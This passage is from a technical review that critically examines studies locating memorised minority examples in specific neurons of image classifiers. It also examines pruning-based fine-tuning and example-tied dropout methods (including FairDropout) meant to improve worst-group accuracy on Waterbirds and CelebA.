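The slides by You and colleagues describe a further test, which resets one layer at a time to its weights from 5 to 40 epochs earlier and leaves the others unchanged. A layer counts as sensitive for a group if resetting it changes the group's accuracy by 1%. The minority groups had more sensitive layers. But one waterbird on land makes up 1.8% of its group, so a single changed prediction is enough to reach the threshold, while landbirds on land need a net change of 35. The smaller groups would probably show more sensitive layers even if every image's prediction were equally easy to change.

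### How many images the shifts represent

The traced network is the one described earlier that failed to fit many of its minority images. It correctly classified only 88 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water (47.83%) and 39 of the 56 of waterbirds on land. All four baseline accuracies correspond to whole numbers of images, which suggests the tracing started from a single trained network.

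The gap between training and test accuracy gives a rough idea of the amount of memorisation. It is about 12 points for each minority group, which corresponds to roughly 22 landbirds on water and seven waterbirds on land.

Seen this way, some of the results look better for the hypothesis. The 11.96-point shift from the two neurons with the largest gradient amounts to 22 landbirds on water. Misclassifying those images would lower training accuracy to 35.9%, almost exactly the test accuracy of 35.7%. That would be consistent with the two neurons accounting for everything the network had memorised about the group. Confirming this would require evidence that removing them leaves test accuracy unchanged, but the published comparison for zeroing covers only the neurons with the largest weights.

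The 10.72-point shift for waterbirds on land is six of the 56 training images. The test shift of 0.31 points is a net change of two images out of 642, which could hide many changes in opposite directions. If the 56 training images were a random sample, a 95% interval for the training shift would run from about 5 to 21 points. The training shift is also the largest for this group among several choices of k, and zeroing five neurons instead of three reduced it to 4.55 points. Because the result rests on six images in what seems to be one network, it justifies little more than repeating the experiment on more networks.

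The problem is reversed for landbirds on water, where the shift of 20.72 points at five neurons is larger than the 12-point gap. If training accuracy fell by that much, the network must have lost some ability that also helps it classify new images.

Part of the contrast between groups has a simpler explanation. A network that is right on 97% of a group probably classifies most of those images with a wide margin, so a small disturbance changes few answers. In a group where it is right about half the time, many images lie close to the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance will change some answers. The CelebA figures fit this account. The slides give accuracies of 99.86% for non-blond men, 97.78% for non-blond women, 85.88% for blond women and 36.99% for blond men, and the shifts after zeroing one neuron increase in that order. However, narrow margins alone would also change predictions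 on minority test images, so they don't easily explain the results for waterbirds on land.

A good control would disable other neurons whose removal disturbs the network's outputs just as much. The slides include a control that disables neurons labelled non-critical, with almost no reported change in any group. But the figures are identical to the last digit whether the pruning removes 0.01% or 3% of neurons. The change for waterbirds on land is 0.002857%, which would mean a net change of one image across about 625 runs. Even if the figures are right, disabling neurons that hardly affect the output would not rule out the margin explanation.

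The gradient ranking also has a problem, because it gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. Under cross-entropy, an image's contribution to the gradient scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This factor is 0.01 for a memorised image with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for a misclassified one with p = 0.1. The ranking for landbirds on water therefore mostly reflects the 96 images that the network had failed to fit. It identifies neurons that would change the loss on those images, which may not be the neurons that produce the 88 correct answers.

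You and colleagues softened their claim before publication. In the January 2025 preprint, they wrote that the results confirm the existence of critical neurons and that memorisation of minority examples "is localized to a miniature set of nodes". In the *Nature Communications* version, they wrote that the finding "suggests" that a small set of neurons contributes more to this memorisation than others do. The data support the later wording better, though they still refer in the abstract to the "ubiquitous existence" of spurious features in a small set of neurons.

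### Searching for the fewest neurons that flip one prediction

Maini and colleagues began with a case where memorisation is easy to identify. They randomly changed the labels of 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained a small ResNet-9 until it fitted nearly all of them. Nothing in a picture of a truck suggests the label "frog", so a network that gives that answer must have memorised it.

For each image x_i with label y_i, the search picks the layer l and neuron j with the highest score:

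(l*, j*) = argmax over l, j of [∇_θl ( ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) − (1/|B|) Σ ℓ(f(x), y) )]_j

Here θ_l is the weights of layer l, and the sum runs over a random batch B of training examples. The first term favours neurons that affect the loss on the chosen image, and the second penalises neurons whose removal would hurt performance on the batch. As printed, the formula does not specify how the gradients of a channel's weights combine into one score.

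The search then proceeds greedily:

1. Score all the neurons and zero the output of the one with the highest score.
2. Check whether the network still gives x_i its training label.
3. If it does, recompute the scores on the modified network and remove another neuron.
4. Stop when the prediction changes, and count the neurons removed.

Tiny, carefully chosen changes can alter a network's answer without affecting anything important. To avoid exploiting this, Maini and colleagues averaged each prediction over five copies of the image with random noise added. They also averaged the counts over 30 training runs.

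Changing the prediction required removing 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, removing fewer than ten was enough. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10 points higher after removing the neurons behind a mislabelled image than after removing those behind a correctly labelled one.

The count detects wrong labels fairly well. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.89. Ranking images by how late the network learns them gave 0.87, and ranking them by how soon it forgets them gave 0.93. The search therefore seems to measure something related to memorisation, although signals that take less computation do about as well.

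Nanfack and Belilovsky ran the search on a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, using 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups. They generally had to remove considerably fewer neurons for the blond men than for the others, and these removals lowered worst-group training accuracy by less. They acknowledge that this does not show that memorisation causes the poor test results, so they also removed the neurons for one blond man at a time and found that worst-group test accuracy rose in about 75% of cases.

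Each removal makes the network call a blond man in the training set non-blond, yet accuracy on the worst test group, which is normally blond men, usually went up. This fits better with neurons that respond to accidental details of one photograph, and so contribute only noise on new photographs, than with neurons that merely detect blond hair. Losing a blond-hair detector should make the network more likely to call other blond men non-blond too.

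Nanfack and Belilovsky report the test only for neurons found from blond men, without a comparison group. The second term in the formula favours removals that lower the loss on a batch of other images, so removing neurons found from blond women might also raise WGA. The test set has only 180 blond men, so a rise of half a point corresponds to one more person classified correctly. The counts also share the margin problem, because a less confident prediction takes fewer removals to change, whether or not the network memorised it. Comparing blond men with other people whose labels the network predicts with equal confidence would help.

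### Two meanings of "critical"

You and colleagues call a neuron critical if disabling it changes accuracy on a whole minority group. The greedy search looks for neurons that are critical for a single image and avoids those that many other images need. A blond-hair detector could rank near the top in You and colleagues' method, but the greedy search would probably pass over it.

This difference may explain why the two sets of CelebA results seem to disagree. You and colleagues found that one neuron affected the training accuracy of blond men more than that of any other group. Nanfack and Belilovsky found that the neurons critical to one blond man had relatively little effect on worst-group training accuracy. If a few shared neurons stored most of the memorised blond men, removing the neurons for one man should make the network forget many others. The greedy results suggest that each image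 depends on its own few neurons. Those neurons may not be critical in the sense of affecting minority examples far more than majority ones.

The test results differ too. You and colleagues treat stable minority test accuracy as a sign that the neurons memorise, whereas Nanfack and Belilovsky report that test WGA usually rises. Both results are compatible with memorisation, since removing a memorised detail could leave predictions on new images unchanged or improve them by removing interference. The published changes from zeroing are absolute values, so the small test shifts on Waterbirds could be gains or losses.

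The findings about layers are harder to reconcile. Earlier studies had placed memorisation in the last few layers, while You and colleagues found influential neurons in early ones. Maini and colleagues tested the earlier studies' conclusion and found critical neurons scattered over many layers, with a similar distribution for mislabelled and correctly labelled images.

Maini and colleagues also reset one layer at a time to its starting weights, froze the rest of the network, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce those labels. Zeroing a few neurons can therefore stop a network from producing a memorised answer without erasing what it has memorised, which makes all of these maps harder to interpret.

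Memorisation may also be more concentrated for some examples than for others. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports a similar search in diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts. Switching off a small number of neurons usually stopped a model from reproducing a training image exactly. When the model reproduced only a template from its training data, stopping it usually required switching off more neurons. For a few prompts, the memorisation was spread so widely that switching off a substantial number of neurons did not remove it.

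### Does locating a behaviour show where to intervene?

Research on language models has cast doubt on the idea that changing a behaviour should start with finding the neurons behind it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using causal tracing. Roughly, this method adds noise to the model's representation of "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer answers "France". It then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. If much of it returns, those layers carry the fact.

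Hase and colleagues then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers that carried the fact. At the editing method's default layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

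They also tried erasing facts, which is closer to removing a memorised image. Across all their editing tasks and methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. Their explanation is that tracing shows where information passes through the model, but an edit elsewhere may be able to override that information.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour resides where the edit was made. They used a standard method to pick out 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, from a model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that pass information between words. Editing those 16 heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of edit at random heads worked much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). So far, this looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness resided in the selected heads.

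Then Wang and Veitch optimised the edit separately for each set of heads. Random sets now often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. Five of 24 heads drawn at random worked equally well when edited alone. The first comparison had therefore shown only that the standard edit suited the selected heads, which does not establish that truthfulness was located there.

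Other researchers think the problem lies in how one locates the components to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that help to express it in the output. It targets the first kind, because editing the second may leave the fact available by another route. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) emphasises how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the model's other knowledge. With the data and the algorithm held fixed, forgetting the target did less damage to everything else in models with less shared structure. This matters for Waterbirds, where a neuron that helps the network recognise a memorised duck may also help it recognise ducks it has never seen.

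The neurons that minority examples depend on can also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a map of a model's components made before further training, but finds that gradient-based methods better anticipate which components will matter later. This favours the gradient ranking. The fine-tuning method that You and colleagues built on their tracing reselects its neurons at every epoch.

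*LACUNA* (2026) cites Hase and colleagues in arguing that success in making a model forget does not depend on targeting the parameters identified as storing the knowledge. It also points out that checking one method of locating knowledge against another is circular, because nobody knows where the knowledge really is and the check shows only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by deciding where the model will store certain data before training on it. Maini and colleagues had applied a similar idea to image classifiers with example-tied dropout, which reserves neurons for memorisation in advance.

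Most of this evidence concerns facts and behaviours in language models, and image classifiers could be different. Hase and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or other methods. Still, neither tracing study compares the neurons it traced with others that disturb the network equally. A WGA gain from targeting traced neurons supports the spurious memorisation explanation only if the same training, tuned just as carefully, gains less when it targets other neurons of similar influence.

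## Fine-tuning against a pruned copy of the network

If a handful of neurons lets a network fit its rare training images, training the network not to rely on those neurons may raise WGA. You et al. built a fine-tuning method on this idea, which penalises differences between the network and a copy of itself without the suspect neurons. WGA on Waterbirds rose by 17 points, but the method also changes several other parts of training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the pruning.

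### The training procedure

The method starts with a network that already has ImageNet weights and trains it by ERM for 40 epochs. Each of the next 20 epochs then goes as follows:

1. Rank the neurons of the current network by the length of their gradient or of their weight vector.
2. Copy the network and zero the top 0.01% of neurons in the copy, which is about three channels in a ResNet-50.
3. Make two random variants of each training image, x′ and x″, by cropping, flipping, rotating and slightly distorting it.
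4. Feed x′ to the full network and x″ to the pruned copy.
5. Update the weights to make the two outputs more alike and to bring the full network's prediction closer to the correct label.

The two networks have the same weights except those the mask removes. Each epoch begins with a new ranking and a new copy, so a neuron that loses influence can be replaced in the mask by another. The preprint's remark that "simply eliminating these critical neurons" improves robustness is misleading, because only the copy is pruned and the full network keeps all its neurons.

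The agreement part of the loss is called NT-Xent:

L_NT-Xent(θ, x) = −log [ exp(sim(r, r_p)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(r, r_k)/τ) ]

The output of the full network is r = f(θ, x′), and the output of the pruned copy is r_p = f(m ⊙ θ, x″), where m is the mask. The r_k are outputs for other images in the batch. The similarity sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to changes in similarity. Minimising the loss makes r more similar to r_p and less similar to every r_k.

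This kind of loss is called contrastive. You and colleagues took it from SimCLR, a well-known method for learning image features without labels, which passes both variants through the same network. The loss takes no account of class, so it pushes two landbirds apart as readily as a landbird and a duck. A second loss supplies the labels:

L_MSE(θ, x, y) = ‖ŷ − y‖²

L_total = L_NT-Xent + λ L_MSE, with λ = 0.2

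The label y is (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other, and ŷ is the network's prediction. A prediction of (0.7, 0.3) for an image with label (1, 0) gives a squared error of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, which adds 0.036 to the total.

The settings list an output size of two for the projection layer. In SimCLR, this layer produces the features that the contrastive loss compares. If it does the same here, each image is reduced to a direction in a plane. The contrastive loss would then act on something close to the classification itself and could do little to shape detailed features.

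### Which images determine the gradient

At each epoch, the fine-tuning method computes the cross-entropy loss of every training image, takes the 256 images with the highest loss and randomly picks 128 of those to compute the gradient. Unlike the tracing experiments, it does not use group labels in this step.

The accuracies of the network from the tracing experiments imply that it misclassified 231 training images, 113 of them from the minority groups. With two classes, every misclassified image has a higher loss than every correctly classified one, so such a batch, made up of the 256 images with the highest loss, would include all 231. Close to half of the batch would therefore be minority images, although they make up only 5% of the training set.

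That finds minority images well without labels, but it is poor at finding memorised ones, because their low loss keeps them out of the batch. The gradient ranking therefore has the same weakness here as in the tracing experiments.

### Why agreement might reduce reliance on the pruned neurons

Suppose the network recognises one training picture of a duck in a forest by an oddly shaped branch, and one of the three pruned neurons detects that branch. The full network predicts "waterbird", but the copy can't detect the branch, so it relies on the trees and leans towards "landbird". If the similarity between the outputs is 0.2 instead of 0.95, and τ is 0.5, the loss on this image is higher by (0.95 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.5. For an ordinary landbird on land, pruning changes the output little and adds almost nothing to the loss. The duck image therefore gets more weight in training even though nobody has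 labelled it as an exception, which You and colleagues call "an implicit rebalancing of the loss".

The network can lower this loss as intended, by learning to recognise the duck's bill with neurons that the copy also has. It can also lower the loss by detecting the same branch with 30 neurons instead of one. The copy would then detect the branch too, both networks would output "waterbird", and the network would have memorised the picture as thoroughly as before. The loss does not favour the bill over the branch. You et al. write that they want to "redirect the influence of these critical neurons to the entire network", which describes either outcome.

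The random variants may help a little, because a branch near the edge of the picture can be missing from one of them. But each crop keeps at least 70% of the picture's area, so two crops share at least 40% of it, and much of the forest usually appears in both. The alterations also leave out colour changes, which would make green or blue backgrounds less reliable. The outputs of the full network and its copy can therefore match very closely when both networks rely on the background. Only the label loss on the exceptions penalises this.

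The mask may also be too small to have much effect. In the tracing experiments, zeroing up to three neurons never changed a group's training accuracy by more than 12 points. For most exceptions, the difference between two random crops may well affect the outputs more than the three missing neurons do. If so, the method is close to ordinary SimCLR with a label loss.

The argument also requires the pruned copy to do worse than the full network on rare images. The description of the method cites Hooker and colleagues (2019) as showing that pruning makes networks less accurate on rare and atypical examples, but the introduction cites the same study as showing that pruning can make a network better at predicting them. *Studying the impact of magnitude pruning on contrastive learning methods* (2022) supports the first reading, citing Hooker's study for the finding that pruned networks forget some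 examples, including rare and mislabelled ones, more easily than others.

### A theory of pruning during contrastive training

*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that pruning during contrastive training can help a network learn rare features, though the argument concerns the smallest neurons and not the largest. The paper analyses a method adapted from work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) and Qian and colleagues (2022). At each epoch, the method zeroes a fraction α of the neurons, starting with those that have the smallest weights, and computes the contrastive loss with the pruned network. It then applies the resulting update to the full set of weights, so the pruning is temporary.

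Their model is a small transformer with one attention layer and one layer of neurons. Each input mixes a few features with noise, and feature j occurs with frequency ε_j. They derive that by the end of training, a neuron encodes feature j with a strength proportional to ε_j/ε_max, where ε_max is the frequency of the most common feature. A feature ten times rarer than the most common one is therefore encoded a tenth as strongly. When feature frequencies are imbalanced, fewer neurons also specialise in a single feature, and more mix several.

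Neurons for rare features are therefore small, and pruning by size removes them first. The loss then rises on inputs that contain those features, so training concentrates on those inputs. In the analysis, pruning strengthens updates for rare features by order α/d and for other features by only order α/d², where d describes the problem's dimension. By the end of training, the network can encode rare features about as strongly as common ones.

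This supports the idea that a network can learn more about rare images if training temporarily removes the neurons they depend on, but it doesn't support choosing the largest neurons. Both accounts could be right, because Liao and colleagues study useful but rare features in unlabelled data, while You and colleagues look for neurons that store exceptions in a network trained with labels. An obvious experiment would be to prune the smallest neurons on Waterbirds. If that raised WGA equally well, it would be hard to argue that the gain comes from disrupting a few large neurons that memorise.

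Liao and colleagues also ran numerical experiments in which pruning restored performance lost to imbalance. The Waterbirds study needs the same comparison of training with and without pruning, but these experiments covered only rare features. In Waterbirds, the background also predicts the wrong answer for the rare groups.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

You et al. tested the method on a ResNet-50 and on ViT-Small, a transformer that divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The table gives WGA on the test set, in per cent, over ten training runs with different random seeds. Each score comes from whichever of the two rankings did better in that case.

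| Network and dataset | ERM | Fine-tuned against the copy | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 | 80.9 | 16.9 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 | 57.8 | 10.8 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 | 76.5 | 23.8 |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 | 56.7 | 9.5 |

WGA rose in all four cases, and on Waterbirds the gains are far larger than the sampling error expected from the size of the test groups. The evidence on CelebA is weaker. If blond men are the worst group both before and after, as is usual, the gains amount to about 19 more of the 180 blond men classified correctly for the ResNet-50 and 17 more for ViT-Small.

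The choice of checkpoint (the saved state of the network used in the final test) does not obviously favour the new method. You and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, from 100 epochs for ERM and 20 for fine-tuning. The ERM baseline is still rather weak, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with ERM after a wider search of settings.

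On Waterbirds, the worst group was a waterbird group before fine-tuning and a landbird group afterwards, which can be inferred from the exact percentages. The ResNet-50's initial WGA was 64.02%, which is 411 of 642 images, and both groups of that size are waterbirds. After fine-tuning it was 80.89%, or 1,824 of 2,255, a size only the landbird groups have. The method therefore raised accuracy on the original worst group, probably waterbirds on land, by at least 17 points. Any further gain in that group would not have raised WGA, which now depended on a landbird group.

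You and colleagues also compared the two networks using Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps of the image regions that most influence a chosen output. In their examples, the heatmaps concentrate on the background for the ERM network and on the bird for the fine-tuned network. This is consistent with the higher WGA, but a few examples can't show how common the change is, and any method that makes a network rely on the bird should produce similar heatmaps.

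### How the result depends on the settings

The gain depends heavily on the training settings. The next table shows results on Waterbirds when You and colleagues changed one setting of the ResNet-50 experiment at a time. Unless otherwise noted, fine-tuning starts after 40 epochs of ERM and lasts 20 epochs, with squared error, λ = 0.2 and a mask over the 0.01% of neurons with the largest weights.

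| Setting | WGA (%) |
| --- | --- |
| ERM without fine-tuning | 64.0 |
| Standard settings | 80.9 |
| Start after 30 epochs | 65.9 |
| Start after 50 epochs | 73.7 |
| Start after 60 epochs | 76.2 |
| Fine-tune for 10 epochs | 55.0 |
| Fine-tune for 30 epochs | 80.9 |
| Cross-entropy in place of squared error | 71.3 |
| Cross-entropy, with 0.1% of neurons pruned | 77.3 |
| λ = 0.01 | 65.3 |
| λ = 1 | 72.4 |
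| λ = 10 | 60.0 |

You et al. attribute the poor result from starting at epoch 30 to ERM not having converged by then. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why starting at epoch 50 is seven points worse than starting at epoch 40.

The result for ten epochs is also odd. The runs of 20 and 30 epochs give the same WGA to two decimal places, because the best checkpoint appeared within the first 20. If the ten-epoch run is the first half of the same training, WGA at the selected checkpoint was nine points below ERM after ten epochs and rose by 26 points over the next ten. Switching to a new loss and a higher learning rate may have disrupted the network at first. Someone who stopped after ten epochs would have concluded that the method lowers WGA.

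At the standard mask size, replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, cuts the gain over ERM by more than half, from 16.9 points to 7.3. With ten times as many neurons in the mask, results with the two label losses differ by only 2.7 points.

You et al. also varied how many neurons they pruned and how they chose them. The neuron counts in the table are approximate, and the last column shows masks that combine the two rankings, each at the stated share.

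| Share pruned under each ranking | Neurons | Largest weights: WGA (%) | Largest gradients: WGA (%) | Both: WGA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 3 | 80.9 | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| 1% | 265 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| 10% | 2,650 | 73.8 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Pruning three neurons works about as well as pruning 27, and pruning 265 works worse. The table has no row for zero neurons, which would be the most informative one, because the results change so little between 27 and three that they might not fall at zero.

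The figure of 0.04% corresponds to one correct image out of 2,255, so it is probably not a misprint. In at least one of the landbird groups, the network classified all but one image as waterbirds. This is far worse than guessing and suggests that the network gave nearly every image the same label. A copy missing the 2,650 neurons with the largest gradients is probably too damaged to produce useful outputs, and training the full network to match it ruins the full network too.

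Another comparison bears on whether the method works by targeting minority images. The method usually computes the gradient from the worst-predicted images overall. You and colleagues also tried computing it from the worst-predicted images of the known minority groups. With 0.01% of neurons pruned, WGA was 74.5% using the minority images and 76.6% using the usual choice. With 0.02% pruned, or about five neurons, the figures were 65.9% and 78.5%.

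This is useful in practice because the method doesn't need group labels to choose neurons, but it is hard to reconcile with the explanation. If the gain came from finding the neurons that minority images depend on, using only minority images to find them should help, or at least do no harm. Instead, choosing a different set of about five neurons to prune lowered WGA by 12.6 points. Either it matters a great deal which neurons are pruned, in a way that the hypothesis does not predict, or results vary widely between runs.

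Variation between runs could well explain some of the differences in the ablations, which seem to be single runs. Every WGA corresponds to a whole number of test images. For example, 71.34% is 458 of 642 and 54.98% is 353 of 642, whereas averages over several runs would usually fall between whole numbers. The ablation figures for ERM and the standard settings, 64.02% and 80.89%, also correspond to whole numbers of images, although they round to the same values as the ten-seed results. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

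The standard settings also have the highest WGA in every comparison that includes them, apart from the tie between 20 and 30 epochs. All reported accuracies are for the test set, so if You and colleagues used these comparisons to choose the settings, 80.9% is an optimistic estimate of what the method would achieve on new data. Starting 10 or 20 epochs later still beats ERM, but by 10 to 12 points instead of 17.

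### What else could have raised WGA

The method differs from ERM in at least four ways: the contrastive loss, the squared error, the learning rate and the pruned copy. Isolating the effect of pruning would require the same fine-tuning with an unpruned copy, and again with a copy that lacks three randomly chosen neurons. Neither the January 2025 preprint nor the published version reports such a run. The slides by You and colleagues include a control that disables non-critical neurons, but only for the tracing experiments.

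The contrastive loss is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gain. With an unpruned copy, the method would be SimCLR plus a label loss, which might itself improve the features or keep the network from fitting individual images too closely. At λ = 10, the squared error has 50 times as much weight relative to the contrastive loss as in the standard settings, and WGA is 60.0%, four points below ERM. Squared error alone therefore probably does not produce the gain. At λ = 0.01, where the contrastive loss dominates, WGA is 65.3%, only slightly above ERM. The gain seems to need both losses, but all these runs used a pruned copy, so they can't show whether pruning adds anything.

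Random cropping and distortion alone are a less likely explanation. You et al. state that they preprocessed images the same way in all experiments, so the ERM baseline probably received the same alterations. But ERM doesn't require the network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same picture, and that requirement could make a network less sensitive to accidental details with or without pruning.

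The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also changes when fine-tuning begins. ERM starts at 0.0001 and halves the rate whenever progress stalls for several epochs. Fine-tuning restarts at 0.0002, so the rate at least doubles at epoch 40, and more than doubles if ERM has already lowered it. This could matter because *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates can make networks more robust to spurious correlations. Continuing ERM from epoch 40 at the new rate would be a simple control.

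Even if pruning is necessary, a random mask would be an important comparison, because zeroing random neurons during training resembles dropout, a common way to stop a network from depending too much on any single neuron. Zeroing three random channels out of 26,500 would usually have little effect on the output, so a fair control would zero enough random channels to change the output as much as zeroing the three largest does. If zeroing the largest still gave a higher WGA, that would be evidence that the choice of neurons matters.

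The method uses group labels for validation. According to the slides, the fine-tuning "does not rely on group labels", which is true of the weight updates and the choice of neurons. But choosing the checkpoint by worst-group accuracy requires a group label for every validation image, 1,199 of them on Waterbirds. You et al. don't report results for checkpoints chosen by average accuracy. Idrissi et al. found that this change lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points for other methods. This method may be especially sensitive to it, because its worst-group accuracy moves from 55% to 81% within ten epochs.

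A rise in WGA also doesn't show that the network memorises less. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Memorization of Spurious Correlated Data*, found that mitigating spurious correlations left the degree of memorisation unchanged. You et al. could test their explanation more directly by repeating the tracing on the fine-tuned network. If the method works as intended, zeroing the largest neurons should now change training accuracy on minority images much less than before, and the gap between training and test accuracy for those images should be smaller. If zeroing had less effect but the gap didn't shrink, the network might have spread its memorised details over more neurons.

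## Reserving neurons for memorisation and dropping them at test time

The fine-tuning method of You et al. has to find the memorising neurons again at every epoch. Another approach is to choose before training which neurons will memorise, then switch them off at test time. Maini and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for mislabelled images, and Nanfack and Belilovsky later applied it to spurious correlations as FairDropout. With tuned settings, FairDropout beats ERM on all five datasets they tried, but they did not run the controls that would show whether the reserved neurons cause the improvement.

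### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off a new random set of neurons at each training step and uses all neurons at test time. In example-tied dropout, a method from Maini and colleagues, the set is fixed for each training example. In every layer, a fraction p_gen of the neurons stays on for all examples. Each example also gets a small subset of the remaining neurons, whose size depends on a second fraction, p_mem. At test time the network uses only the shared neurons.

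Take a layer with ten neurons and three training images:

| Image | Neurons switched on |
| --- | --- |
| A: duck on a lake | 1–4, 5 and 6 |
| B: sparrow in a forest | 1–4, 7 and 8 |
| C: duck in a forest, beside an oddly shaped branch | 1–4, 9 and 10 |
| Any new image | 1–4 |

The network could get C right by learning that this branch means "waterbird". Suppose that each training step on C adds one unit of this branch detail to the shared neurons and one to neurons 9 and 10. Suppose also that each step on A or B removes 40% of the branch detail from whichever neurons are on, because training on those images moves the weights in other directions. After one round of C, A and B, the shared neurons hold 0.36 units and neurons 9 and 10 hold one. After three rounds, the shared neurons hold 0.54 units and neurons 9 and 10 hold three.

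If three units are enough to classify C confidently, its loss is now close to zero and C stops changing the weights. Two more rounds of training on A and B reduce the branch detail in the shared neurons to 0.07 units. Neurons 9 and 10 keep all of their branch detail because no other image activates them. The shape of the bill helps classify all three images, so every step strengthens it in the shared neurons.

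The 40% is invented, but real networks show this kind of interference. Maini and colleagues compared the average gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled images in a ResNet-9. While the network was learning the mislabelled images, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was mostly below −0.75, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Hedderich, 2026) found that conflict with other training data makes language models forget passages they had memorised through repetition.

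The ten-neuron example also shows why the method might not help with spurious correlations. A and B both fit the rule that water means "waterbird" and forest means "landbird", and only C contradicts it. In Waterbirds, the ratio of examples that fit the rule to those that contradict it is 95 to 5. The shared neurons, which the network uses at test time, therefore learn the background rule too. Once neurons 9 and 10 have brought C's loss to zero, training on C no longer pushes the shared neurons to use the bill. Bayat and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulation, where a model that could memorise the exceptions never switched to the true feature.

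Dropping the neurons that memorised an example does no harm when its label is wrong, because the shared neurons could learn nothing useful from a truck labelled "frog", but they could learn something useful from a correctly labelled duck in a forest.

### Results on mislabelled images

Maini and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the training labels in three image datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They then trained a ResNet-9 on each, with example-tied dropout after every layer. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy with the assigned neurons on, then off.

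| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 / 90.8 | 99.3 / 3.1 | 79.3 / 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 0.1 | 99.0 / 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 / 95.8 | 99.6 / 1.4 | 89.5 / 89.6 |

Accuracy on mislabelled images is the share for which the network gives the wrong label from the training set, so lower is better. The 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to what a network with no memory of those labels would score. Such a network would give the wrong training label 1.9% of the time if it misclassified 17.3% of images, as this one does in the test, and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels.

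Accuracy on new images improved less, by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on SVHN. The network also misclassified about 9% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images. When Maini and colleagues looked at such errors, most of the images were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Minority images in Waterbirds are unusual but valid, so a network may well misclassify them too.

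Choosing the two fractions involves a trade-off between isolating memorisation and maintaining accuracy. With p_mem at 0.2, raising p_gen from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images from 86.9% to 95.0%. But accuracy on mislabelled images also rose, from 2.8% to 6.9%, which suggests that the larger set of shared neurons memorised more.

For comparison, Maini and colleagues trained one network with ordinary dropout and another with only 40% of its weights. Both still fitted more than 99% of the mislabelled images, so limiting a network's size or adding noise to it doesn't stop it memorising. These comparisons cover only training accuracy, so they don't show which network would do best on new images.

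Memorisation of atypical images with correct labels may be harder to isolate than memorisation of wrong labels. Maini and colleagues repeated their layer-retraining experiment on atypical images and found that no single layer was needed to classify them correctly. They concluded that memorisation of atypical examples is more dispersed.

### How FairDropout works

FairDropout adapts example-tied dropout to larger, pretrained networks. Nanfack and Belilovsky usually insert it at one point in the network instead of after every layer. If the preceding layer has H neurons, p_gen × H of them are shared and (1 − p_gen) × H are reserved. Each training example gets a fixed, randomly chosen fraction p_mem of the reserved neurons. With p_gen = 1, no neurons are reserved and the method reduces to ERM.

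In a ResNet-50, FairDropout can be placed after any of the network's four main blocks of layers. For BERT, a pretrained language model, Nanfack and Belilovsky suggest adding a new linear layer just before the classifier and placing FairDropout there, to keep the pretrained features intact. They also try it directly before the classifier. They tune the position like any other setting, because a background and a negation word probably enter a network's features at different depths.

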